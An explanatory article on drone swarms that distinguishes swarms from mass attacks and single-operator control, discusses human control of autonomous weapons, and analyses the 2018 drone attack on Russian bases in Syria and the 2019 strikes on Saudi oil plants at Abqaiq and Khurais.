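# Drone swarms and AI-coordinated attacks: the combat record and the claim that human operators cannot keep pace

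## What is a drone swarm, and what does controlling one mean?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that exchange information as they move and adjust their actions to one another's. The vehicles can be aircraft, boats, submarines or ground robots, though most of the public debate is about aircraft. Armed forces see uses for swarms in searching large areas, deceiving an enemy and saturating defences, which means presenting more targets in a short period than the defence can engage. Some argue that if dozens of weapons coordinate with each other faster than anyone can follow, no human operator can really control the attack or the defence against it.

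How far that reasoning applies to an attack depends on what kind of group was flying. News reports are a poor guide to this because they call almost any group of drones a swarm. Some Western outlets used the word for the 13 home-made aircraft that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, although Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* pointed out that those aircraft followed preset GPS coordinates and could not cooperate. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) found that coverage of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh also used the word for drones that flew on programmed routes or under remote control. Light shows are called swarms too, such as the 1,218 drones Intel flew at the 2018 Winter Olympics. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that an external computer commanded every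 one of them.

### Mass attacks, single operators and swarms

In a mass attack, many drones or missiles attack together without exchanging information in flight. Planners can still coordinate the attack well by setting routes and take-off times in advance so that the weapons arrive together. CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* classes Russia's "mobs of drones" against Ukraine as mass attacks. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, suggests calling such attacks "proto-swarms".

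In a single-operator, multiple-platform arrangement, one person directs several uncrewed vehicles through software. The vehicles may or may not communicate with each other, since one application can send commands to many drones at once even if none of them has any data about the others. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, argues that this term best describes most of what people now call swarming.

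The vehicles in a swarm must exchange information and adjust to one another, but a swarm doesn't need any particular number of them. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite would accept two, while others require at least 40.

This usage is not settled, and some writers want a looser test while others want a stricter one. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) sets a much stricter test, which it illustrates with an imagined battle between two sides of 500 drones each. The Blue drones fly scripted formations under one operator, and each picks a nearby enemy and avoids collisions. The Red drones share one picture of the battle, assign themselves to targets one to one, and keep doing so when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Only Red counts as a swarm under this test, and a group that follows a leader drone does not qualify either. Bates's company sells the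 kind of distributed software that the test demands, so the paper's claim that nobody has a real swarm calls for some caution. The distinction is still sound, because several Blue drones can be wasted on the same enemy and the Red drones have a way to avoid that.

*Defining the Swarm* (Haider and Schmidt, 2022) instead proposes defining a swarm by coordinated behaviour that an observer can see. Haider and Schmidt, German officers who wrote for a NATO-linked air power centre, start from the view of the defender, who sees dots moving on a screen and cannot tell what software produces the movement. They would therefore treat any group that seems to operate together as a swarm until there is proof otherwise. This is sensible for a gun crew but far too broad for the question of human control, because it would include a well-timed mass attack regardless of what happens inside the group after launch,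 which is what that question is about.

### How a swarm coordinates

The simplest ingredient of a swarm is flocking. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) animated birds on a computer without drawing a path for each one. He gave every bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. The flock moves together even though no bird leads it or takes account of the whole group.

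*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses a related rule for simulated drones in battle. The pull between two drones at distance *r* is (1/*r*)(1 − 2/*r*), in arbitrary units, and drops to zero once they are 3 units apart. The pull is −1 at a distance of 1, which means the drones push each other strongly apart. It is zero at a distance of 2 and a faint 0.08 at 2.5. The drones therefore tend to settle about 2 units from their neighbours, while a separate term drives each one towards its destination.

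Whoever writes such rules controls the outcome only indirectly. Reynolds described spending a lot of time trying to get simulated flocks of birds to move as he intended. Among military swarms, Verbruggen rates those without a central planner as the hardest to jam and also the hardest to predict.

Flocking keeps drones together but does not determine which drone attacks which target. The group also needs a way to divide up tasks, and the crudest is a fixed order. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has used one for more than 20 years, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. The first missile in a salvo takes the most important target, the second takes the next most important, and so on. More flexible schemes differ in how they assign tasks. A single leader can assign them all, or a chain of sub-leaders can pass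 them down. The drones can also decide among themselves by a vote or an auction, or each can react to its neighbours until a division of labour emerges. Central planning makes the group's behaviour easier to predict, but losing the leader can cripple the group. Many roboticists would not call a centrally planned group a swarm.

In an auction, each drone sends out a number, such as its distance from a target, and a shared rule determines the winner. Clark and colleagues use a rule that assigns the nearest drone to the most urgent target, then the nearest remaining drone to the next most urgent, and so on.

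All of this requires the drones to exchange data. Under ordinary remote control, each aircraft has its own radio link to the operator. In a mesh network, each drone also passes on its neighbours' messages, so an operator in contact with a single drone can reach them all. If one relay crashes, messages take another route. But this adds radio traffic. Ten drones make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and even if each drone exchanges data only with its neighbours, every relayed message takes up airtime. Ukrainian analysts cited in The Straits Times in 2026 thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely for this reason.

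Radio links are also open to jamming, false signals and hacking. Drones can avoid this by using no radio and watching each other instead, as fish in a school do. Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly have wings of different colours, so that each can follow the one ahead by camera and take over that drone's target if it misses. A V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead may go before its turn, and those behind may follow it.

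### Three drones and two targets

Suppose drones A, B and C approach a radar and a missile launcher. A commander has listed both as targets and ranked the radar first.

| Drone | Distance to radar | Distance to launcher |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 km | 5 km |
| B | 4 km | 3 km |
| C | 6 km | 4 km |

Under the auction rule the radar goes to A and the launcher to B, with C in reserve. Then gunfire destroys A.

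In a mass attack there is no reserve, because the planner had to commit C before take-off. If the plan sent A to the radar and B and C to the launcher, and A is lost, the launcher takes two hits and the radar survives. A single operator controlling all three drones may still be able to hit the radar, provided the operator notices that A is gone, picks a replacement and has a working link to it. That is easy enough with three drones but difficult with thirty when several are lost at once.

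In a swarm, A's regular messages stop and the remaining drones run the auction again. B is now the nearest to the radar, so B takes the radar and C takes the launcher. No person has done anything. B has also changed target although nothing happened to B, and an operator who had watched it fly towards the launcher would see it turn away for no visible reason. (If A had only lost its radio, the same thing would happen, and A and B would both hit the radar.)

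Drones can gain a lot by exchanging data. Clark and colleagues simulated vehicles that search an area while some are lost at random, and counted only the findings that reached base. Letting nearby vehicles share data changed how performance depended on group size, rather than just improving it by a fixed amount.

Still, the drones in the example changed little that a commander would care about. They only reassigned targets among themselves from a list that a person had drawn up. If the program had let them add a truck they found on the way, they would have coordinated in the same way, but under less human control, because a person would no longer have chosen every target.

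### Where the person stands

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that steering each member of a swarm by hand is impossible and would defeat the purpose, so human control has to shift to the group as a whole. Much of that control also moves to before launch, when people set the objective, study the possible targets, choose the weapon and fix the conditions for its use. This is delegation in advance, in which a person sets the targets, area, time and limits, and the machine acts within them.

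People usually describe human control after launch in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these terms to categories in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention, though an operator can override the supervised kind.

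The phrase about groups of targets is open to interpretation. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the commander's choice still covers a lone tank in the same area that may not have belonged to the formation. When a person delegates the choice in advance, the result depends on how closely what the machine finds matches what the person had in mind, and that match gets worse with time.

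Flying in a swarm and choosing targets without human approval are separate capabilities. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, could find and destroy radar emitters by itself. A swarm can fly to an area together, share out positions, and then circle until a person approves each strike. Even a drone that can run a whole mission may leave the final decision on targets to a person. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to do so with an operator "on the loop", meaning in a supervisory role, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

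"Out of the loop" is similarly ambiguous. A drone on a fixed GPS course can't be recalled, but a person chose exactly what it would hit. With a weapon that searches for anything resembling a tank, the person chose only a category of target, and the weapon may also be impossible to recall.

Military writers tend to discuss speed in terms of the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) credits to the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. An air-defence crew sees a contact on its radar (observe), works out that it is a drone heading for a fuel depot (orient), picks a gun to engage it (decide) and fires (act), then looks again. The side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished, so the opponent acts on outdated information.

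The observe-orient-decide-act loop helps show why speed matters, but it can mislead about the role people play. Software may greatly speed up observing and orienting and leave the decision to a person, who then has more time to make it. When people delegate to a weapon in advance, they make their main decision before its sensors have observed anything. Lundgren and Wood therefore ask which functions are autonomous, and they consider a machine that tracks a target a person has identified much less troubling than one that finds the target itself.

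### Four questions for any attack

Four questions separate the things that the word "swarm" runs together.

1. Did the drones exchange information in flight? Simultaneous arrival is weak evidence, since a timetable produces it too. Radios in the wreckage, the software or an account from the operators can show more.
2. Did one drone's action depend on another's? Drones may exchange positions merely to avoid collisions. A drone that takes over a lost neighbour's target is doing something more.
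3. Who or what chose the target? A person may have picked a set of coordinates, a particular object or only a type of object, and in the last case the machine made the final selection.
4. When was the last human decision? It may have come hours before impact or a second before it.

The answers can combine in ways that the usual picture of a swarm would not suggest.

| Case | Exchange in flight? | Mutual dependence? | Who or what chose the target? | Last human decision |
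|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass attack on preset coordinates | No | No | A person | At launch, perhaps hours before impact |
| Single drone that hunts for radars | No | No | The machine, within a category | At launch |
| Swarm that circles until an operator approves each strike | Yes | Yes | A person | Shortly before impact |

The swarm is the most advanced of these technically, and it is also the one in which a person decides last.

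## What happened at the Russian bases in Syria in January 2018?

On the night of 5 to 6 January 2018, small armed drones flew towards two Russian bases in western Syria, Khmeimim air base in Latakia province and the naval facility in the port of Tartus. Khmeimim was the headquarters of Russia's military operations in the country, and President Vladimir Putin had visited it less than four weeks earlier to declare victory and announce a partial withdrawal. Almost all the details of the attack come from the Russian defence ministry, which had good reason to present the night as a success.

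Russia's defence ministry issued its first statement on 8 January, and the military news site The War Zone reprinted it in *Russia Says January 5th Attack On Its Syrian Air Base Was By A Swarm* (2018). By this account, Russian forces detected 13 small aircraft "at a significant distance", ten heading for Khmeimim and three for Tartus. Crews of the Pantsir-S, a short-range air-defence system with missiles and 30 mm guns, shot down seven. Electronic warfare units, which jam or deceive an opponent's radio and navigation signals, took over the other six. Three landed intact outside the base and three exploded on hitting the ground. The ministry reported no casualties and no damage.

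Other versions circulated at the time. Dmitry Sablin, a Russian legislator, said there were 31 drones, but a ministry official denied this to the state news agency TASS on 10 January. Defense Update reported that some drones reached the perimeter of the air base, and that machine-gun fire and Pantsirs brought down three of them. Air & Space Magazine inferred from the ministry's figures that roughly half the drones got through. That doesn't follow, because the electronic warfare units may have dealt with six of the drones before any Pantsir crew needed to fire.

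It is also unclear what "took over" means. A drone that steers by satellite can lose its position if someone jams the signal, and it will then probably drift or crash. To land it at a chosen spot, the defender would have to send false signals that make its autopilot miscalculate its position and steer there. The ministry claimed the landings were controlled. *Swarm Attack on Russia's Military Facilities in Syria* (McDermott, 2018) cites a Russian commentary that mentions only blocked GPS signals and cut communications, and notes that nobody identified the equipment. The three explosions on contact with the ground would fit a crash just as well.

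### The aircraft

On 11 January the ministry displayed two of the captured drones in Moscow. Major General Alexander Novikov, head of the General Staff's office for drone development, described them in a briefing. RNT Foundation's *Russia “Missiles & EW Defeated Drone Swarm Attack”* (2019) reposts the transcript. The drones had the kind of engines used in grass-cutters and motorised bicycles. Aaron Stein of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told reporters that the airframe resembled an oversized toy plane made of plywood, according to the NZ Herald.

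The guidance was simple too. Before take-off, someone loaded a route and a release point into each drone. In flight, the autopilot got its position from satellite navigation and its altitude from a pressure sensor, and used small motors to move the control surfaces when the drone strayed from its route or altitude. At the release point, the drone dropped its bombs. The drones were miniature bombers, unlike the one-way attack drones of later wars, which carry a warhead and destroy themselves on the target.

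Novikov said each drone carried ten 400-gram bombs packed with metal balls, effective over an area of up to 50 metres. That is 4 kg per drone and 52 kg for all 13. The War Zone pointed out in *Russia Offers New Details About Syrian Mass Drone Attack* that one of the ministry's own photographs shows a drone with eight bombs. The site judged that such weapons would work best against people in the open.

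More surprisingly, the ministry said it had used data from the captured drones to trace them to Muazzara, a village in rebel-held Idlib province more than 50 km away, and that the design could fly about 100 km. According to an analysis by the consultancy IHS Markit, cited in the Anchorage Daily News' *Who is attacking Russia's bases in Syria* (2018), most of the drones Islamic State had used against America's allies could fly no more than one or two kilometres. The War Zone suspected that Russia might have had a motive to exaggerate, because a distant launch site makes the area around the base look secure. Still, a winged aircraft with a petrol engine can plausibly fly much further than a small battery-powered quadcopter.

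### What outsiders could check

Novikov said that nobody could have developed such drones in a makeshift workshop. He said the preset coordinates were more accurate than any available on the internet, and that the builders must have trained in a country that makes and uses drones. DFRLab, an open-source research group at the Atlantic Council, found in its *#PutinAtWar* article on the attack that he had shown maps of the flight routes but no concrete evidence for these claims. It also found the parts on sale online, including a similar engine on AliExpress.

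Bellingcat, another group that investigates from public sources, reached a similar conclusion. VOA's *Who Was Behind the Drone Attack on a Russian Air Force Base* quotes it as calling the need for state support "dubious". The builders could have found all the materials locally, and the only fairly advanced part, the GPS antenna, was standard in commercial drones. Bellingcat had seen the same design elsewhere in Syria, though never on this scale. The Daily Beast's *Black Market Sold Drones Used in Russian Base Attack* reported finding the drones for sale on a social media arms market. Even TASS carried an interview that undercut the ministry, in which Denis Fedutinov, the editor of a Russian magazine on uncrewed aircraft, said the drones were built in makeshift conditions from civilian model-aircraft parts.

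Novikov was right that owning the parts is not enough. Making 13 aircraft fly tens of kilometres and drop bombs where intended also takes calculation and test flights. But militant groups in Syria had recruited people with technical skills from many countries, and rebels in Idlib clearly could learn this kind of work. Lawfare describes how Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group there, later built drones in houses, garages and converted schools. That evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so it only indirectly supports the case that the 2018 drones were built locally.

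All of these checks concern the hardware. They seriously weaken the claim that a foreign state must have helped, but they can't confirm how many drones attacked or whether the defenders stopped them all.

### The attack on New Year's Eve

Khmeimim had come under a deadlier attack six days earlier, and reports often merge the two. The ministry said a mobile group of militants fired mortars at the base on 31 December and killed two servicemen. It did not announce this until 4 January, a day after the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported at least ten wounded and seven aircraft destroyed: four Su-24 bombers, two Su-35S fighters and a transport plane. The ministry called the report of destroyed aircraft fake.

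A Russian journalist, Roman Saponkov, then published photographs of damaged planes. DFRLab matched structures in the background to Khmeimim, so at least some aircraft were probably damaged there. One photograph showed a Su-24 with the number 29 and a torn tail, but a video dated 5 January showed an intact Su-24 with the same number. Because of small differences in the paintwork, DFRLab thought the video might show a different aircraft that had been given the old number, though it allowed that the plane might have been repainted or the video filmed before the attack. DFRLab concluded that the damage was worse than the ministry wanted known, but the evidence does not prove that Russia lost seven planes.

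The New Year's Eve attack may not have been carried out with mortars. An unnamed source told the Wall Street Journal that the attackers had used home-made drones that night as well. Maxim Suchkov of the Russian International Affairs Council noted that no rebel group was known to be within mortar range of the base, and a pro-government militia said it had found a drone nearby on about 1 January. On 4 January Russian air defences shot down two more home-made drones over Latakia, according to Al-Monitor (2018). The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Repels Coordinated Drone Attack in Syria* describes the New Year's Eve attack as a combined drone and artillery attack.

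If drones did take part in the earlier attack, its two deaths may belong in the history of drone warfare. But the 13 drones used on 5 to 6 January did not cause them. Accounts that merge the attacks blame those drones for deaths and wrecked planes that even the ministry's critics date to the earlier attack.

### Who was responsible?

No rebel group claimed the drone attack, although Syrian rebels usually boasted of their operations online. Kommersant's military sources blamed Ahrar al-Sham, an Islamist rebel group. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, blamed an unnamed Islamist faction in Latakia. Syrian opposition media suspected a pro-government militia backed by Iran. Islamic State was an unlikely culprit because its nearest positions were hundreds of miles away. A previously unknown "Free Alawites Movement" claimed responsibility, but nobody could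 confirm that it was active in Syria.

On 12 January Russia announced that guided artillery shells had killed the attackers and destroyed their workshop in Idlib. The ministry said the same militants had carried out the New Year's Eve attack, but The War Zone noted in *Russia Says it Blew Up Terrorists Behind Syria Drone Attacks* (2018) that the ministry still had not named the group.

Russian officials had meanwhile hinted at several foreign sponsors. On 9 January a ministry source told TASS it was a "strange coincidence" that a US Navy Poseidon patrol aircraft had flown over the Mediterranean for more than four hours during the attack. The next day the ministry disclosed letters reminding Turkey's military and intelligence chiefs of their duty to enforce the ceasefire in Idlib. On 11 January Novikov said that a chemical plant in Ukraine made PETN, the explosive in the bombs. PETN is common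 worldwide, and the Ukrainian fact-checkers StopFake found that the plant could not produce it. Putin said the same day that he knew who had paid for the attack and how much. He ruled out the Turks but named nobody, according to Defense News' *Russian military shows drones it says came from Syria raid* (2018).

In October 2018, Russian Deputy Defence Minister Alexander Fomin openly accused the United States of involvement. He told a security forum in Beijing that a single crew had operated the 13 drones while an American Poseidon aircraft patrolled for eight hours. He said the drones drew back when they met Russian jamming, and the Poseidon then took manual control and looked for gaps in the jamming to send them through, according to TASS's *US reconnaissance plane operated drones that attacked Hmeymim* (2018). The Associated Press' *Russia claims US aircraft took control of drones in attempted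 attack* (2018) noted that Fomin did not say when this had happened or whose drones they were. The number of drones and the presence of the Poseidon, however, point to the January attack.

Fomin's story fits badly with what his own ministry had said nine months earlier. The patrol had doubled in length. Novikov had described flights programmed in advance, and had shown slides of the routes that the captured drones actually flew, without mentioning any retreat or second approach. Manual control also requires a radio link to each drone, and Fedutinov thought the drones might have had no channel for sending back reconnaissance data. (The ministry wasn't consistent even in January: one official credited the militants with the ability to send commands to drones tens of kilometres away.)

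The Pentagon denied any role. Air Force Times' *Did US drones swarm a Russian base* (2018) added that nobody had publicly shown a Poseidon commanding a fleet of drones, and that Airbus had only that month managed to control five drones from a crewed aircraft, in a test area over the Baltic. Rob Lee, a specialist on Russian defence policy, asked in the same article why Russia would publicise an American attack on its base and then do nothing about it. He thought Russia found it easier to blame the Americans than to admit it was unprepared for crude drones. The October claim deserves little weight because no recording, intercept or flight log supports it.

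### Was it a swarm?

The word "swarm" came mostly from the press. The ministry's statement referred to "massive application" of drones, and Novikov spoke of a massed launch and a group. The War Zone announced that the age of drone swarms had arrived, but the same article called the attack very loosely coordinated and contrasted it with the networked force a major power might field. VICE's *How Russia Says It Swatted Down a Drone Swarm in Syria* and McDermott also used the word. Air & Space Magazine objected to it and proposed "a loose formation" instead.

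The objection is right on the January evidence. Nobody has reported any exchange of data between the drones. One carried a video camera, which Novikov said was for control and correcting the aim, but sending pictures to a person on the ground would not let the other drones coordinate. There is also no sign that one drone's actions depended on another's. Each had its own assigned release point, and if a Pantsir destroyed one, the rest could not take over its target.

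A person chose those points, and the last human decision apparently came at launch, except possibly for the drone with the camera. The ministry gave no speed, but at an assumed 100 km/h, a flight of 50 to 100 km would take 30 to 60 minutes. This was a mass attack on preset coordinates, not a swarm. Fomin's version would not make it a swarm either, since it has a crew controlling the drones almost until the end, which is more human control than in the January account.

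The attack did show that people with little money could threaten a major air base from tens of kilometres away with several aircraft at once. Novikov said that the attackers launched the drones from one place within a short time, so those sent to the same target would arrive at roughly the same time. The ministry gave no arrival times, so it is unknown whether the drones also reached both bases at the same moment, as talk of a synchronised attack implies. Fedutinov said that the drones were far cheaper than the weapons that shot them down, and that air defences designed for large aircraft might struggle to hit them.

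By Russia's account, Pantsir crews on round-the-clock alert and electronic warfare units repelled the attack that night, with people operating both systems. A ministry spokesman said in September 2018 that Russian forces had destroyed 47 drones around Khmeimim in the previous month, and Lee agreed that the defences had improved since January. It is harder to judge how close the crews came to being overwhelmed in the first attack, because neither the ministry's statement nor Novikov's briefing said how far away the drones were when the crews detected them or how much time the crews had left to fire.

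## What happened at the Saudi oil plants in September 2019?

Early on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two oil plants in eastern Saudi Arabia and stopped more than half of the country's oil production. Saudi Arabia had spent billions of dollars on air defence, but nobody has reported that its crews shot down any of the weapons. By contrast, Russia said the defenders at Khmeimim had stopped every drone.

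Most of the details come from two investigations. Colonel Turki al-Malki, a Saudi military spokesman, showed wreckage to the press in Riyadh on 18 September, and Trevithick (2019) described his briefing in *Here's All The New Info You Need To Know*. A United Nations panel that monitors the arms embargo on Yemen inspected the plants and the wreckage at Saudi Arabia's invitation and published its results in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020).

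### The attack

Abqaiq, the main target, is the world's largest plant for stabilising crude oil. It removes hydrogen sulphide and makes the oil less volatile so that ships can carry it. Khurais is an oil field further inland with its own processing plant.

The weapons reached Khurais first. According to the panel, at least four cruise missiles hit it between 03:31 and 03:48. They struck four of its five stabiliser towers, each at the same spot in the lower third. The attack on Abqaiq lasted from 03:41 to 03:50, with at least 18 hits, some on stabiliser towers and the rest on the large tanks that separate gas from oil. Nine of the 11 tanks were hit, three of them twice.

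Al-Malki said that 18 drones had attacked Abqaiq. Three more cruise missiles crashed in the desert before reaching a target, and at least some of them were apparently heading for Abqaiq too. That makes 25 weapons, but the real number was probably higher. The Saudi count of drones is the same as the panel's minimum count of hits, so it may leave out drones that crashed on the way. The panel thought that some weapons had malfunctioned, because two tanks at Abqaiq and one tower at Khurais escaped damage. (Counts of the hits at Abqaiq also vary a little. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives 19 impact points, from satellite photographs that the US government released.)

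The one-way attack drones were triangular and about two metres across, with a warhead in the nose and a small rotary engine at the back. The missiles were 5.6 metres long and had jet engines. By the panel's estimates, the drones flew at 180 to 210 km/h and the missiles at up to 735 km/h. Over 500 km, roughly the distance from southern Iraq or south-western Iran to Abqaiq, a missile would need about 40 minutes and a drone about two and a half hours. If both came from the same area, the attackers must have launched the drones nearly two hours before the missiles for everything to arrive within the same 20 minutes. This is consistent with the description of the attacks as "synchronized" by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but the attackers could have synchronized them simply by scheduling the launches.

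### The effect on oil supplies

The attack cut Saudi oil production from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million. The lost 5.7 million barrels a day was over half of Saudi output and about 5% of world supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*. Abqaiq alone could process 7 million barrels a day, or about 7% of world production capacity, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Saudi Arabia crude oil production outage affects global crude oil* (2019).

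Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $60.22 a barrel on the Friday before the attack. On Monday 16 September it rose by as much as 19%, to $71.95, according to the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (2019). It closed at $69.02, still the largest one-day rise in a decade. By the time the agency published its October report, Brent was about $2 cheaper than before the attack.

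Prices fell back largely because repairs went quickly. Khurais resumed production after 24 hours, and by 17 September Abqaiq was processing 2 million barrels a day. Aramco filled its orders from storage and other fields, and reported no injuries. It later said it had restored production levels within 11 days, but Fortune (2019) reported in October that the company did not expect to recover its full capacity of 12 million barrels a day until the end of November.

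### Who made the weapons, and who launched them?

Yemen's Houthi movement, which a Saudi-led coalition had been fighting since 2015, claimed the attack within hours. Its spokesman said it had used ten drones. That cannot be right, because there were far more than ten impacts and some of the weapons were cruise missiles, as United Nations officials told the Security Council that December. The Houthis then said they had used several types of drone from three launch sites, including a new model that could drop four separate bombs. They promised to show the new model but had not done so when the panel finished its report. They also said they had video from a drone over Abqaiq, but Trevithick found that they had apparently shown only old, altered Google Earth pictures.

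The panel tested the claim by estimating how far each weapon could fly. It divided the weapon's fuel capacity by its engine's burn rate, then multiplied the result by its speed.

| Weapon | Fuel | Time in the air | Estimated range | Distance from Houthi territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, main tank only | 25 litres | About 3 hours | 540–630 km | 1,200 km to Abqaiq |
| Drone with a possible second tank | 35 litres | About 4¼ hours | 760–900 km | 1,200 km to Abqaiq |
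| Cruise missile | 212 litres | About 68 minutes | About 800 km | 1,000 km to Khurais |

The panel acknowledged that these figures are rough. One UN member state told it that the drone held 60 litres of fuel. By the same calculation, that would carry the drone more than 1,300 km, far enough to reach Abqaiq from Yemen, but the panel did not believe that so much fuel would fit inside the fuselage. The missile estimate assumes that the engine burns fuel at its maximum rate throughout. If it burned a sixth less at the same speed, the missile could just about cover 1,000 km in a straight line.

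However, the damage showed that the weapons had reached Abqaiq from the north or north-west and Khurais from the north or north-east. Yemen lies to the south, so they don't seem to have flown straight from there. A surveillance camera at Khurais also recorded a missile coming from the northern side. The United States gave the UN data from one drone's flight computer, which placed the drone about 200 km north-west of Abqaiq shortly before the strike. The panel could not verify this, but it matches the pattern of damage. A weapon from Yemen would have needed a long detour to arrive from the north, and it probably didn't have enough fuel for that.

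The panel concluded that the Houthis did not launch the attack, though the summary of the same report says only that they are "unlikely to be responsible". It did not name anyone else. It considered whether the Houthis could have launched from another country or from a ship and thought this highly unlikely, because the operation was complex and they had no suitable platforms. (Saudi and Iraqi officials told Fortune (2026) that Houthi emissaries had worked in an Iraqi militia operations room behind a much later drone attack, but that is no evidence of such an arrangement in 2019.)

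A separate UN investigation looked at where the weapons were made. According to Crisis Group, the Secretary-General reported in December 2019 that the UN could not yet independently corroborate that they were Iranian. Six months later, in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020), the Secretariat assessed that both the missiles and the drones were "of Iranian origin".

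The Secretariat's best evidence on the missiles was a shipment the US Navy seized from a boat in the Arabian Sea in November 2019. Missile front sections from the boat and rear sections from Saudi Arabia had the same structure and materials, and carried identical reference numbers and project labels. The seized navigation parts had Farsi markings. The Secretariat also traced two fuel-pressure sensors to a distributor in Iran. The drones had engines similar to one that Iran exhibited in 2014, and gyroscopes similar to one in an Iranian drone that reportedly came down in Afghanistan in 2016. A manufacturer had exported one ignition coil to Iran, but that coil came from a May 2019 attack with the same type of drone, not from Abqaiq.

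Iran's mission to the United Nations rejected these findings in its *Letter dated 24 June 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). It argued that the sensors were common industrial parts whose serial numbers anyone could forge, that a similar appearance in media photographs proves nothing about origin, and that the Secretariat had neither the mandate nor the expertise for such work. The objection about photographs is fair, but the letter does not explain the matching labels or the Farsi markings, which are harder to dismiss than a resemblance between engines.

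Proof that Iran made the weapons would not prove that it launched them. The same type of missile hit Abha airport in south-western Saudi Arabia in June and August 2019, and the panel thought that other attacks with these weapons had come from Yemen, so the Houthis probably had some of them. The range and the direction of approach count against a Houthi launch on 14 September, but the Secretariat's report on the debris adds no evidence about either.

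### The launch site

Al-Malki called the attack "unquestionably sponsored by Iran" but did not say where it had started. US officials said it came from Iran itself. On a map at his briefing, a line through the places where the three failed missiles had landed led back to southern Iraq. Trevithick thought there might have been several launch sites, perhaps including boats in the Gulf. An unconfirmed video apparently showed drones or missiles over Kuwait that night. That would fit a launch from south-western Iran, since weapons from there would probably have had to cross Kuwait to arrive from the north. It would not rule out Iraq, however.

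A Reuters investigation in November 2019, carried by The National, gives the most detailed account of an Iranian decision. Three officials familiar with the meetings and a fourth person close to Iran's decision-making said Iranian commanders had discussed attacking Saudi oil plants at five or more meetings, starting in May. One unnamed Middle Eastern source said the weapons had left from Ahvaz air base, according to a summary in Daily Alert's *Inside Iran's Plot to Attack Saudi Arabia*. In *Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?*, an analysis of public satellite data, oballinger instead presumes they were launched from Omidiyeh, a different base in the same part of Iran.

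The United States reportedly had radar tracks that supported its view, but it did not release them at the time. The panel also could not inspect items such as flight recorders and guidance systems, despite numerous requests to Saudi Arabia. Even so, it is well established that the weapons were Iranian, and very likely that they were not launched from Yemen. Iran probably also ordered the attack, but the public case for this depends on anonymous officials. There is still no public proof of where the weapons were launched.

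### Why the defences failed

A US defence official told CNN that Saudi and American systems had neither detected the launch nor engaged the missiles (*The billions Saudi Arabia spends on air defenses may be wasted*, 2019). One reason was that much of the missile defence faced Yemen.

The direction matters because the Patriot, the American system that was Saudi Arabia's main defence against missiles, has a radar that does not rotate. It points towards the expected threat, as Binnie explains in *Divided attention*. Accounts differ on which way the radars faced. Binnie told CNN that a battery just east of Abqaiq faced Yemen, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, also thought the Patriots there faced south. The Washington Institute's *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia’s Air Defenses*, by the Gulf specialist Michael Knights and the US Air Force officer Conor Hiney, found that most of the defences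 around the targets faced east. None of these accounts describes a radar at Abqaiq facing north-west.

The Patriot radar at Abqaiq may not have been on. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites map the ground with radar in the same frequency band, so an active Patriot radar leaves visible interference in their images. oballinger found no such interference at Abqaiq in the three months before the attack, and only three instances since 2017. The satellites pass over only about every five days, so they could have missed a radar that ran for a day or two, but they are very unlikely to have missed one that ran continuously.

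The same images show that a Patriot radar at Saffaniyah, an oil plant further north, had been switched on by 9 September for the first time in at least three years. The analysis suggests that Saudi Arabia may have had some warning and guarded the wrong plant, but it does not rule out coincidence. One radar is weak evidence that Iranian war plans leaked.

The weapons also flew low. Radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so a low-flying weapon stays hidden until it is close. A source familiar with the investigation told CNN that the missiles would have avoided the Gulf, where Saudi and US radars were strongest. According to Defense Mirror's *Patriot Missile Batteries Under Fire For Missing Yemeni Drones*, Michael Duitsman, a missile proliferation researcher, said the oil plant, its support buildings and a nearby village blocked the Patriot radar's view to the north-west.

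That left the short-range weapons, which were older and designed with crewed aircraft in mind. Abqaiq had Shahine missiles and 35 mm guns with Skyguard radars. Duitsman put the range of these radars at 20 km against a full-sized aircraft and assumed half that against a small drone. The radars would also have had to distinguish the drones from reflections off the ground. By their own count, Saudi forces had intercepted more than 230 ballistic missiles from Yemen, but those come in high and are visible from much further away.

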